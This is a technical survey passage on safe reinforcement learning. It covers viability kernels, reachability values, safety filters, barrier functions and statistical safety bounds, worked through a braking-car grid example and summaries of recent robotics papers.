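| (7,3) | 3.5 | 2 of 3 | never | 0% | 3.7% |
| (8,3) | 4.5 | 2 of 3 | never | 0% | 2.2% |
| (10,3) | 6.5 | 2 of 3 | never | 0% | 0.4% |
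| (11,3) | 7.5 | 3 of 3 | never | 0% | 0.2% |

With reliable brakes, time to failure and V_D separate dead-ends from viable states but are the same for every viable state. Clearance and action share vary among viable states even when nothing is random, but they measure protection against different mistakes.

Clearance protects against errors in position, so at (8,3) the car could still stop if the wall were four cells nearer than the driver thinks. A larger action share makes a wrong action less likely to take the car out of the kernel. A driver who picks one of the three actions at random leaves the kernel with probability 2/3 at (4,3), 1/3 at (8,3) and 0 at (11,3). The crash probability falls by two-thirds between distances 6 and 7 because a failed brake has the same effect as holding speed, which becomes viable at 7. Accelerating also becomes viable at distance 11, but this matters less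 because a brake failure never speeds the car up.

The two measures can rank states differently. A car parked two cells from the wall has a clearance of only 1.5, yet every available action is viable. At (10,3) the clearance is 6.5, but accelerating leads to a dead end.

Clearance and action share also differ in whether an agent can always avoid a decrease. If the clearance is 4.5 now, some policy keeps it at 4.5 or more forever. Action share can fall whatever policy the agent follows. Suppose a room has three doors that all lead into the same corridor, where only one action avoids failure. The agent has three viable actions in the room, but only one at each step after leaving it.

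### Learning how many actions are left

Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, built a learning method around the number of viable actions. For a deterministic system, let Λ(s) be the number of viable actions in state s, or their total length or volume if actions are continuous. The measure for a state and an action together is

Λ_Q(s, a) = Λ(s′),

where s′ is the next state. At (8,3), braking leads to (6,2), where two actions are viable, so its score is 2. Holding speed leads to (5,3) and scores 1, and accelerating leads to a dead-end and scores 0. An action is viable exactly when its score is positive, so Λ_Q contains the viability kernel as well as a ranking of the actions.

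Learning Λ_Q requires no model of the dynamics. After each transition, the agent updates its estimate for the action it took. If the agent failed, it sets the estimate to 0. Otherwise, it sets the estimate to the number of actions at s′ with positive estimates. The zeros spread backward from failures, much as removals do in the set recursion. For finite sets of states and actions, Heim and colleagues prove that the estimates of all unviable actions reach 0 if the agent keeps sampling every state-action pair at random forever.

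The estimates of viable actions must start high, because estimates that start at 0 stay there, as in the "everything is unsafe" solution. High initial estimates, however, lead the agent to try actions that end in failure. Heim and colleagues handle this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value at an untried point from nearby samples and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. They use its predictions to define an optimistic set and a cautious set. The optimistic set includes every action with at least a modest probability of being viable, and the algorithm uses it to count actions. The cautious set includes only actions with a higher probability of being viable, and the agent picks the most uncertain action within it. If the cautious set is empty, the agent takes the action most likely to belong to it. This method leads to fewer failures but no longer guarantees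 convergence.

They tested it on two simulated systems, each with one state variable and one action variable. In the first, a spaceship hovers above the ground under gravity that grows stronger as it descends. The initial estimate was deliberately poor, and most of it lay outside the true viable set. After 250 samples the estimate had nearly converged, and 8% of the samples had ended in failure. The second system was a runner, modeled as a mass on a spring, that chooses its leg angle before each landing. Starting from a cautious estimate around a known running gait, the algorithm found most of the viable set in 500 samples, of which 8% again ended in failure.

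Heim and colleagues describe the reduction in failures as significant, but they report no failure rate for an agent that explores without the measure. We therefore know from the two figures how often the method failed, but can't calculate how many failures it prevented. The runner example does illustrate why a graded measure helps. Along most of the boundary, the number of viable actions shrank gradually, so the algorithm could infer, with few or no failures, where that number would reach zero. Along one edge the number dropped abruptly, and the agent had to fail repeatedly to find the boundary there.

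The paper also claims that once an agent reaches a state where Λ is above a chosen level, it can keep Λ above that level indefinitely. The room with three doors is a counterexample. The claim is certain to hold only for a level of zero, where keeping Λ above the level means staying viable.

### Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues study a way of looking further ahead than the next count. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms add a bonus for the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln n, when it chooses evenly among n actions. The agent then maximizes

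expected discounted reward + α × expected discounted entropy,

where α is the *temperature*. Designers usually add the bonus to encourage exploration, but it has another effect near a boundary. A safe policy can spread its choices only over viable actions, so its entropy in a state cannot exceed the logarithm of their number. At speed 3, the limit is 0 at distance 4, 0.69 at distance 8 and 1.10 at distance 11. An agent that values future entropy therefore has a reason to avoid places where few actions are viable, and states that lead to such places.

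Massiani and colleagues argue that adding up the number of viable actions along a path would be a worse guide than the entropy of the agent's own policy. A policy would get credit for actions it never takes, including actions that lead to states with almost no viable actions left. With entropy, a policy gets credit for an action only if the agent sometimes takes that action and so reaches the states it leads to.

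The first theorem concerns policies that may use only viable actions. As α grows, the optimal policy approaches the one that maximizes entropy alone, and its total discounted entropy never decreases at any viable state. The second theorem replaces the prohibition on unviable actions with a penalty for failure. For any temperature and any tolerance δ, a large enough finite penalty ensures that, in a viable state, the agent's probability of taking each action that leaves the kernel is at most δ. If δ is small enough, the most likely action is always viable, so a policy that always takes it is safe.

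The penalty has to grow with the temperature α. If two actions are equally good except that one carries a discounted penalty of 10, the agent takes the penalized one with probability 1/(1 + e^(10/α)), which is 0.005% at α = 1 and 27% at α = 10.

Both theorems assume deterministic dynamics with finitely many states and actions, and neither shows that the policy withstands disturbances. The evidence on that comes from experiments. In a grid world with a cliff, a higher temperature moved the agent's most likely path away from the edge. Massiani and colleagues then trained agents on two systems with continuous states and actions. One was a pendulum that earned reward for leaning toward an angle it could not hold, and the other was a hopping robot. The researchers added no disturbances during training, then tested each agent by adding random noise to its most likely action. The table shows how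 often the agents avoided failure, averaged over 25 training runs with 100 test episodes each. The pendulum's controls ranged from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1.

| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1 | Pendulum, noise up to 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
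| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The pendulum agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright, which lowered their reward but left room to recover. The hopper results are harder to interpret because some agents trained at high temperatures learned to stand still, which is a robust way to avoid falling but fails at the task. Success without noise was also lower at temperature 1.0 than at 0.8, and results varied widely between training runs, so differences in how well the agents learned may explain part of the pattern. In both tests the noise changed the agent's actions, and having many viable actions to choose from should help with that kind of disturbance. Neither test included a heavier body or a weaker motor.

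### Choosing among failures

A driver in a dead-end can still choose between actions. With reliable brakes, neither V_D nor the action share can rank them, because at all ten dead-ends V_D is −1 whatever the driver does and the action share is 0.

The reachability value can rank actions that all lead to failure, if the margin function distinguishes between failures. So far every crashed car has had a margin of −0.5. Suppose its margin is instead minus the speed at which it hit the wall. A driver at (6,4) who keeps braking hits the wall at speed 1, so the value of braking is −1. A driver who holds speed for one step and then brakes hits it at speed 3, so the value of holding speed is −3. The failure probability is 1 in both cases, but the reachability value is higher for the milder crash.

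Braking also gives a longer time to failure here, since it delays the crash from the second step to the third. In other situations, delay and severity conflict. Suppose a driver can steer into a hedge on the next step, with margin −1, or into a concrete wall 20 steps later, with margin −4. The wall gives a longer time to failure, but the hedge has the higher reachability value. Discounting can reverse the order of the reachability values. At γ = 0.9, the sign-preserving equation, which already loses the margins of viable states, gives −0.90 for the hedge and −0.49 for the wall. Delay can still be useful in practice, because the driver's model may be wrong and the wall may turn out to be avoidable.

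Several methods from 2026 switch objectives at the boundary. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains an agent to seek reward with viable actions while its safety value is nonnegative, and to reduce the worst future violation otherwise. In an infeasible state, the target policy takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's reachability value and β sets how strongly the policy prefers milder failures. At (6,4), with the margins based on impact speed and β = 1, the driver would brake 88% of the time. Li and colleagues state that this does not guarantee recovery, since hard safety is generally unachievable in such a state.

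On two simulated running and swimming tasks with speed limits, the method averaged 0.0 and 0.5 steps over the limit per episode, while the four other methods averaged at least 6.5. These results do not isolate the benefit of minimizing the violation. The tests counted violations but did not measure how severe they were, and on a separate navigation task, setting the guidance away from violations to a quarter or four times its usual strength made little difference.

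*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division to learning from recorded data. Its method, FOCAL, raises expected reward in states it classifies as feasible and lowers the predicted violation in the others, while staying close to the recorded actions. FOCAL met the safety limits on every benchmark task in the paper.

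With positive values for safe states, the margin function ℓ in FOCAL is either 1 (no violation) or −25 (violation). An exact undiscounted reachability value would therefore be −25 at every dead-end, which is no more informative than V_D. But Keswani and colleagues train with the discounted safety Bellman equation, whose exact solution N steps before an unavoidable violation is 1 − 26γᴺ. At γ = 0.99, this is −22.5 ten steps ahead and −8.5 a hundred steps ahead. So in a deterministic system, the action with the smallest predicted violation is the one that postpones the violation longest. A designer who wants an agent to prefer a hedge to a wall has to give them different values in ℓ.

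States can also be ranked by adding up costs. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) defines a state as safe for a given budget if some policy keeps its expected discounted cost within that budget. Because the cost is an expectation, the definition also applies when outcomes are random. As with the threshold on a failure-cost critic, a budget that is too large admits dead-ends. If the cost of a crash equals its impact speed, the lowest discounted cost at (6,4) is 0.81 at γ = 0.9, so a budget of 1 admits this state although the crash is certain. The sum also treats many small violations like one large one, whereas the reachability value depends only on the worst moment.

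### Metres, probabilities and bad brakes

Any measure based on clearance depends on the designer's choice of ℓ, which can take considerable judgment. For example, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* combines a car's distance from an obstacle with a measure of its stability against skidding. Because these have different units, the method divides each by a positive scale factor and takes a smoothed minimum of the results. The scaling does not move either separate boundary. The smoothing makes the combined margin slightly lower than the true minimum, so slightly more states count as unsafe.

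The scale factors can still change which maneuver scores higher. Suppose one maneuver has a distance margin of 3 and a stability margin of 1, and another has 1.5 and 4. Without the smoothing, each maneuver's score is its lower margin, so the scores are 1 and 1.5 and the second maneuver ranks higher. If the designer divides distances by 3, the scores become 1 and 0.5 and the ranking reverses. The paper reports larger combined margins for its method than for its baselines, but the size of that advantage depends on the scale factors as well as on the driving.

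The share of viable actions also depends on how the actions are defined. If an engineer splits the car's brake command into two commands with the same effect, the share at (4,3) rises from one in three to one in two, although the car is no safer. Duplicate commands can distort an entropy bonus in the same way.

States with the same clearance can have different crash probabilities. The states (1,0), (1,1), (2,2), (4,3) and (7,4) all have a clearance of 0.5 m, but if the brakes fail one time in ten, their crash probabilities are 0%, 10%, 19%, 27% and 34%. A state with a larger clearance can also have a higher crash probability. At (8,4) the clearance is 1.5 m and the crash probability is 28%, almost three times that at (1,1).

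A margin in state space need not protect against an error in the model. Suppose the engineer computed clearance assuming reliable brakes, but on a wet road only every second attempt to brake slows the car, starting with the second. A car at speed v then covers v² cells before it stops, instead of v(v−1)/2.

| Speed | Clearance needed on the wet road, computed for reliable brakes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
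| 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 10.5 |

A rule that keeps the clearance at 4.5 or more protects the car at speeds 1 and 2 but not at 3 or 4. At (8,3), the driver could misjudge the distance by four cells and still stop on a dry road, but the car hits the wall on the wet road. To protect against weak brakes, an engineer has to include them in the dynamics, as in the robust kernel, or at least make the required clearance increase with speed.

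Learning also introduces errors in the value itself. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that a learned reachability value can be too high or too low. A network covering many obstacle arrangements can therefore misclassify a doomed state as safe in a rare arrangement, with no indication of the error. They train their network so that any remaining error makes states look less safe than they are.

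If the error in the value is known to be at most ε, raising the threshold from 0 to ε ensures that no unsafe state is judged safe. Li, Kim and Herbert prove this for their safety critic and show that, with a threshold of 0, every state wrongly judged safe has a true value between −ε and 0. How serious such a mistake is depends on ℓ, because a small negative value can mean a gentle touch or a fatal crash. Li, Kim and Herbert use a threshold of 0 in their experiments and say it is hard to know in general when the error bound holds.

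## What it takes to turn a learned boundary into a guarantee

An engineer who knows the viability kernel and the dynamics exactly can keep the agent safe with a *safety filter*, a rule that allows any action leading to another state in the kernel and replaces any other action with one that does. If the system is deterministic and starts in the kernel, the agent never fails, and the filter blocks an action only if it would make failure certain.

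The first property holds because, from any state in the kernel, some policy avoids failure forever. After that policy's first action, the rest of the policy still avoids failure forever, so the next state is in the kernel too. The filter therefore always has at least one action to allow, and every step stays in the kernel, which contains no failures.

The second property follows from the definition of the kernel, because a blocked action leads to a state from which every policy fails. Any filter that keeps the agent safe must block that action, so no safe filter can be less restrictive. In the car example, a 20-cell road has 90 kernel states with three actions each. The filter blocks 30 of these 270 state-action pairs and leaves the rest to the driver.

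The same argument works with disturbances if the robust kernel replaces the kernel and the filter allows an action only when the next state stays in the robust kernel under every allowed disturbance.

### One wrong state is enough

Suppose a learned classifier labels 99 of the road's 100 states correctly but counts the dead-end (6,4) as safe. The filter then lets a driver at (10,4) hold speed and reach (6,4), where every action leads to a state that the classifier correctly rejects. The filter has no action left to allow, and the car crashes. A driver who always wants top speed will crash this way from distances 10, 14 and 18.

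Training an agent behind a faulty filter can make crashes more likely. Suppose the reward is again the car's new speed, with γ = 0.9 and no penalty for crashing. From (10,4), the best safe policy earns 8.05, while a policy that holds speed into (6,4) and then brakes until it hits the wall earns 9.05. An agent that maximizes reward will therefore learn to use the gap in the filter.

Wrongly rejecting a savable state can also break the proof. If the classifier rejects (4,3), a car at (7,4) has no permitted action, although braking into (4,3) would save it. The proof requires a set of states that the agent can always stay inside, and a classifier can be very accurate on average without providing one.

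A low error rate also gives less assurance when an agent makes many decisions. The filter in *CrossSafe* makes 25 decisions per second, or 90,000 per hour. If one decision in 10,000 were wrong, the filter would make nine errors an hour, any of which could let the robot into a dead-end.

Part of the problem is that reinforcement learning maximizes the expected return over starting conditions that the designer chooses, whereas safety concerns every condition from which the agent could stay safe (Yu et al., 2026, *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*). A policy can do well on common conditions and fail on rare ones that a better policy would survive. In the paper's driving example, an agent that trains equally often in every kind of weather learns more slowly in snowstorms, where staying safe is harder.

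Training only on the worst condition does not solve this, because it may be a condition that no policy can solve. If an adversary could always start the car at (6,4), every policy would score equally badly and the driver would learn nothing. To avoid this, So and colleagues learn which conditions are feasible while they train the policy. As with the car's stops and crashes, a success proves that a condition is feasible, but a failure may only mean that the policy is poor. Their classifier therefore keeps training on conditions that some earlier policy solved, labeled as feasible. If these labeled examples make up 90% of the training examples for a condition, an ideal classifier gives that condition at least a 0.9 probability of being feasible, even when the current policy fails there, while it always gives an infeasible condition 0.

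On simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method's policies, but gaps in coverage may remain.

### Simulating the way out

With an accurate simulator, an agent does not have to trust its learned value function. Hsu and colleagues treat the learned policy as a possible escape plan and check the plan before each decision:

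1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The simulator applies that action and then follows the learned reach-avoid policy.
3. If the simulated run reaches the target without failing, the agent takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the reach-avoid policy's action instead.

If the agent starts in a state from which the learned policy succeeds, it always has a working plan, because it takes a new action only if that action passes the check and otherwise continues with the plan that passed before. To stay safe after arrival, it must also be able to remain safe in the target, as a parked car can.

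At (10,4) in the car example, the simulator would try holding speed and then braking. The simulated car would crash, so the real one would brake immediately. At (11,4), the same test would end with the car stopped at distance 1, so the driver could hold speed.

For the two Dubins cars described earlier, simulation reduces the false-success rates from 6.6% and 7.9% to zero. They must be zero because the check and the outcome are the same simulated run. The rates of wrongly predicted failure hardly change, at 4.8% and 2.5%, because simulating a poor policy does not improve it. These results do not show how often false successes would occur with an inaccurate simulator, but Hsu and colleagues expect them to stay far less common than with the learned value alone if the inaccuracies are small.

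### Checking the boundary in advance

Simulation checks one state at a time while the agent is running. Formal verification tries to prove beforehand that a whole set is safe. For a learned value function V, a verifier has to establish two facts:

- No state with V(s) ≥ 0 is in the failure set.
- From every state with V(s) ≥ 0, some action leads to another state with V(s′) ≥ 0.

If both hold, the states with V ≥ 0 form a controlled invariant set that contains no failures, and the filter proof works with this set in place of the kernel. This is true even if V differs from the true reachability value, whether it gives the wrong margins or leaves out part of the kernel.

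For the car, a computer can check all 300 combinations of state and action. If V were positive at (6,4) and correct elsewhere, the second condition would fail there. A continuous system has infinitely many states, so the verifier also needs a bound on what can happen between the points it checks. Suppose V changes by at most L per unit of distance, and one step of the dynamics multiplies the distance between two states by at most M. If the state space is divided into cells of radius r, and some action from a cell's center leads to a value of at least LMr, then the same action leads to a nonnegative value from everywhere in the cell.

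The number of cells grows as fast as it does in the grids described earlier. A verifier can save work by bounding the network's output over large regions and dividing only those where the bounds are too loose. Hsu and colleagues still describe such checks of learned components as computationally intensive.

The exact kernel would fail this test, however small the cells, because the best action at its boundary keeps V at exactly zero and the test requires slightly more than zero. A set that passes must be smaller than the kernel, so that the agent has some control to spare at the set's boundary.

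Control barrier functions make this spare control explicit. A *control barrier function* h is positive inside the safe set, and at every state there some action must satisfy

∇h · f(s, a) + κ h(s) ≥ 0,

where f gives the rate of change of the state and κ is a positive constant. In words, h may fall, but only at a rate proportional to its current value. It then stays above h(0)e^(−κt), which never reaches zero.

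The continuous braking car has distance x, approach speed v and acceleration between −1 and 1. With a barrier function of the form h = x − cv², the car must brake at a rate of at least 1/(2c) when h = 0 to satisfy the barrier condition.

| Candidate | Braking needed at the boundary | What the set contains |
|---|---|---|
| x − v²/4 | 2, twice what the car can do | Some dead-ends |
| x − v²/2 | 1, full braking | The exact kernel |
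| x − v² | 0.5, half braking | A smaller safe set with braking to spare |

The condition also restricts the driver before the car reaches the boundary. With h = x − v²/2, κ = 0.5 and a speed of 2, the driver may accelerate freely at distance 10, may hold speed but not accelerate at distance 6, and must brake at half strength or more at distance 4. The exact filter would let the driver do anything until the car reaches the boundary. A barrier filter intervenes more smoothly but gives the driver less freedom.

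Distance alone would not work as a barrier function. The distance x changes at rate −v, which the driver cannot alter instantly, so no action would help a car that is still moving when it reaches the wall. A valid barrier function must account for speed, and finding one is as hard as finding a controlled invariant set.

### Growing a safe set from a small verified core

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) verify only a small *base set* around a resting point, inside which a simple linear controller can keep the system forever. Outside this set, a learned *backup policy* is meant to bring the system into it. The certified set contains every state from which the backup policy reaches the base set within a time T without failing on the way.

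For the car, let the base set be all parked cars and let the backup policy be full braking. On the 20-cell road the certified set grows as follows:

| Steps allowed for the backup | Certified states, out of 90 in the kernel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 59 |
| 3 | 76 |
| 4 | 90 |

The set grows from the inside, so a short horizon or a badly trained backup policy leaves out savable states but never includes a dead-end. The neural network that controls the backup needs no separate verification, because each successful run proves that its starting state is savable.

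Yun and colleagues train the system in two phases. In the first, the backup policy gets a value of βᴺ if it reaches the base set safely after N steps and 0 if it fails, with β below 1. For the car at β = 0.9, full braking from (7,4) takes four steps and has value 0.656, while every dead-end has value 0. Faster arrivals have higher value, so training with this discount lets the backup reach the base set from more states within T.

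The second phase trains a task policy with an extra final layer that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that meets a barrier condition. The barrier function is the smaller of two numbers: the lowest safety margin along the backup's simulated path and the margin inside the base set at the path's end. The layer calculates how a small change in the current state would shift every point on that path, which lets it express the condition as linear limits on the action. The backup's action always meets these limits, so there is always at least one action the layer can choose.

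The resulting theorem covers any task policy, even an untrained one. It assumes that the agent starts in the certified set, that the dynamics are deterministic and known to the engineer, and that the action enters them linearly. To stay safe between decisions, the agent must also act often enough, and the dynamics must not change too abruptly. Yun and colleagues say the equations for the dynamics could be replaced by a differentiable simulator, which also calculates how its outputs respond to small changes in its inputs.

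The method was tested on two simulated tasks whose reference paths deliberately leave the safe region. In one, a vehicle had to follow a weaving path without leaving its lane. In the other, a drone with ten state variables had to stay below a ceiling while following a loop that rose half a meter above it. The table covers ten training runs per method, each with 1,000 episodes. Tracking error is the typical deviation from the reference position, so it cannot be zero for a safe controller.

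| Method | Safe episodes, lane | Tracking error, lane | Safe episodes, drone | Tracking error, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Explicit barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Ordinary learning with a large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

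The learned backup tracked better because it certified more states. It could recover from 84% of the drone states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed backup. Near the ceiling, it could recover from 69.3%, compared with 35.5%. The drone's explicit barrier function did badly partly because it could use only thrust, not rotation, to avoid the ceiling. In a separate test on the lane vehicle with a longer horizon, the certified set covered 98.18% of a numerically computed maximal safe set on the cross-section that Yun and colleagues evaluated.

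Model predictive shielding also relies on a recovery policy, yet the vehicle left its safe region in 2.2% of the lane episodes. Yun and colleagues attribute these violations to sampled control: the controller acted only at intervals during the test, a condition that a proof about a controller may not cover.

Removing the final layer from the trained drone controller left no episode safe, because the task policy had learned to rely on the layer's corrections. Adding the layer only after training restored full safety, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse than with the layer present throughout. The layer runs quickly, taking 0.34 milliseconds per decision for the vehicle and 0.62 for the drone.

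The perfect safety record is weaker evidence than the theorem. All tests ran in simulation with dynamics that the method was given, so they check the implementation but not whether the model is accurate. In the lane task, ordinary learning with a large penalty was also safe in all 10,000 episodes, although it had no proof of safety.

### What samples can prove

Trial runs can provide a different kind of guarantee, even without a model. If an agent completes N independent runs without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N. This bound is 1% for 299 runs, 0.3% for 1,000 and 0.03% for 10,000. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. The 10,000 safe episodes with the large penalty come from ten separately trained policies, so they only show that each policy's failure rate is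 below 0.3% per episode.

*Conformal prediction* uses samples to correct a learned boundary. An engineer collects n states from which the backup policy failed and raises the safety threshold to the highest of their learned values. If the next such state comes from the same distribution, its value is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 999 states, that is 0.1%. If this threshold makes the filter too cautious, the engineer can lower it until nine of the 999 values lie above it, which raises the bound to 1%.

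The 0.1% is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can give a worse threshold. *Scenario optimization* bounds this risk. With the threshold at the highest of 999 values, the chance that it misses more than 0.3% of doomed states is at most 5%. The bound weakens as the engineer uses the same samples to choose more settings. For a miss rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, choosing one setting takes 299 samples, while choosing ten in a convex problem takes about 1,570. A neural network has too many settings for this, and training it is not a convex problem, so the engineer trains it first and then uses fresh samples to choose only the threshold.

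Both bounds depend on new states resembling the calibration data. A filter changes where the agent goes, and an agent trained to seek reward may, like the driver at (10,4), head for states where the learned value is too high. The engineer therefore has to collect calibration states by running the same agent and filter that will be deployed, and collect them again if either changes.

The approaches require different knowledge and protect different sets of states:

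| Approach | Needs a model? | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating the learned policy | Yes, an accurate simulator while the agent runs | Every state from which the learned policy succeeds |
| Formal verification | Yes, equations or reliable bounds on the dynamics | Every state in the verified set |
| Control barrier condition | Yes, to know how actions affect the motion | Every state in the barrier function's safe set |
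| Growing a base set | Yes, known dynamics or a differentiable simulator | Every state from which the backup reaches the base set in time |
| Bounds from samples | No, but independent runs under the conditions of use | A new state from the same distribution, up to a stated probability |

The recovery theorem for learning from recorded data, described earlier, needs no model either, but the recordings alone cannot establish the accuracy it requires.

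### Good results without a proof

Many methods train the policy with a learned reachability value but do not certify the result. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yu, Ma and colleagues used this value to constrain reward maximization. Ganai and colleagues list the method as model-free, designed for deterministic systems without disturbances, and tested with up to 112 state variables, including lidar readings. RESPO extended this line of work to random dynamics in 2023. Yun and colleagues place the 2022 method among those that may perform well in tests but provide no formal guarantee.

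In October 2026, Rao and colleagues combined reward and safety in a single value function. Apart from a small discount term, their update takes the smaller of the agent's expected return from an action and the safety value of its current policy. The return is smaller when the policy is comfortably safe, so the agent pursues reward. If the policy is heading for failure, the safety value is smaller, and further reward cannot raise the action's value.

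For the cap not to interfere with safe behavior, safety values must be large compared with rewards. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply the margin function by a constant K. A sufficient value is

K = (2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ),

where R_max is the highest reward and δ is the lowest safety value of any policy that stays in the kernel, before scaling. For the car, with R_max = 4, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, K is 808. Such large multipliers can make training numerically unstable, so in practice the researchers tune K as high as they can.

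Disturbances are modeled as an opponent who sees the agent's action before choosing how to interfere. An action is *kernel-preserving* if the next state stays in the robust kernel with probability 1, whatever the opponent does. Rao and colleagues assume finitely many states and a separate table entry for each combination of state, action and disturbance. They prove that a value function that selects only kernel-preserving actions continues to do so as learning proceeds. Value functions close enough to meeting this condition move toward it. A policy that takes only kernel-preserving actions keeps the agent in the kernel against every sequence of disturbances.

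The theorem does not show that learning gets close enough from any starting point. It also assumes that the safety estimate is clearly negative for every action that could leave the kernel. The estimate uses the discounted safety Bellman equation, so the bias described earlier can violate this assumption. In the car example, holding speed at (10,4) and braking afterward makes a crash certain, but its safety value is +1.36 at γ = 0.9 and −0.30 at γ = 0.99.

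The experiments used neural networks instead of tables, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge breaks the strict guarantee. On 11 simulated locomotion tasks with a trained opponent, the average safety cost per episode rounded to 0.00 on seven tasks and was at most 0.03 on the others. On the ordinary hopping task, where the new method averaged 0.03, a separate safety filter had no violations but earned only about a third as much reward as the new method. On one walking task, the filter earned less reward and also had a higher safety cost, 0.35 compared with 0.01.

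A trained opponent can also be weaker than the worst allowed disturbance, as the learned defender was in the two-car game described earlier.

### Filters that work from images

A robot in a kitchen or a warehouse often has no list of exact positions and speeds, only readings from cameras and joint sensors. An *encoder*, a neural network, compresses these readings into a list of numbers that the safety filter takes as input. The filter can distinguish doomed states from savable ones only if the encoder maps them to different lists.

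A photograph of the car six cells from the wall doesn't show its speed. The car can still stop at speeds 0 to 3 but not at speed 4, yet all five states look the same. A filter that receives only the photograph must either reject all five states or accept the dead-end. A better algorithm cannot recover the missing speed, so the filter needs several frames or a speed sensor.

*CrossSafe* uses a pretrained encoder that combines color and depth images with the position of each part of the robot. The encoder works from a single observation and does not explicitly represent how fast the parts are moving, so *CrossSafe* adds their speeds, along with other features such as position and orientation. It trains a reachability value on five tasks for two-armed robots, such as stacking blocks. In each test, the robot's path contained an obstacle that the ordinary planner had no information about.

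Without a filter, the robots hit the obstacle in 64.1% of episodes. The filter reduced this to 39.8% for robots it had trained on and 49.8% for unfamiliar robots, though the collision rate for one unfamiliar robot rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. The task success rate also fell, from 32.2% to 23.7% on familiar robots and to 29.4% on unfamiliar ones. The researchers state that the learned filter provides no formal guarantee.

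Adding the features did not reduce collisions. The collision rates without them were 37.1% and 49.7%. Contacts were gentler with the features, averaging 103 newtons instead of 134 on unfamiliar robots. Missing speeds can make the problem impossible in principle, but something else seems to have caused most of the collisions here.

The discount factor may be one cause. *CrossSafe* uses γ = 0.9 at 25 decisions per second. Suppose the clearance stays at 2 centimeters until an unavoidable collision in which the robot and obstacle overlap by 2 centimeters. Under an exact solution of the discounted equation, the state seven steps (0.28 seconds) before the collision still counts as safe. With more clearance beforehand, the warning comes later.

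Computation could also be too slow on a real robot. Each decision took 73 milliseconds on the researchers' graphics processor, but making 25 decisions per second allows only 40 milliseconds for each. The tests ran in simulation, with the planner and filter synchronized.

### When the model is wrong

A guarantee computed from a model of a car on dry roads does not hold on ice. The same limitation applies to every approach that relies on a model, including simulation, whose predictions are only as accurate as the simulator. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not yet cover uncertain dynamics or constraints that depend on perception.

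Robust analysis can provide a guarantee without assuming one exact model. The engineer specifies a set of possible model errors, treats them as disturbances, and computes the robust kernel. The filter then keeps the real system safe as long as the actual errors stay within that set, even if nobody knows in advance which ones will occur.

This protection costs freedom. On the 20-cell road, each additional brake failure that the engineer allows for removes ten states from the safe set:

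| Brake failures allowed for | States in the robust kernel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 70 |
| 3 | 60 |
| no limit | 20 |

With no limit, only parked cars remain in the robust kernel. If a disturbance could also push the car one cell forward at every step, even a parked car would eventually reach the wall, and the kernel would be empty. Ganai and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can be too conservative and suggest using probabilities where the dynamics are random. The engineer then has to be able to trust those probabilities instead of the limits.

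Eisele and colleagues try to reduce what a guarantee requires by learning where the model is reliable. They train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The filter must avoid both failures and regions where the models disagree too much. The agent therefore begins in a small region, collects data there, and retrains the models. As the reliable region grows, the filter restricts the agent less.

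The filter trains on a reward of 1 for each step in the safe and reliable region and a penalty of 1/(1−γ) for leaving it. The resulting value gives a lower bound on the expected time before the agent leaves. With γ = 0.99, a value of 50 on a scale from −100 to 100 means an expected time of at least 138 steps. The bound is on an average within the model, so it does not rule out an early failure.

In tests on balancing a pole on a cart and controlling a simulated walking robot, the method reduced failures during training by a factor of at least 100 compared with established safe-learning methods, while matching or exceeding their performance. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to the real environment only to the extent that the learned model is accurate throughout the region treated as reliable. Disagreement between models is an imperfect test of this accuracy, because models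 trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. For example, if the data include only stops on dry roads, the models may all predict that a car's brakes will work on ice.
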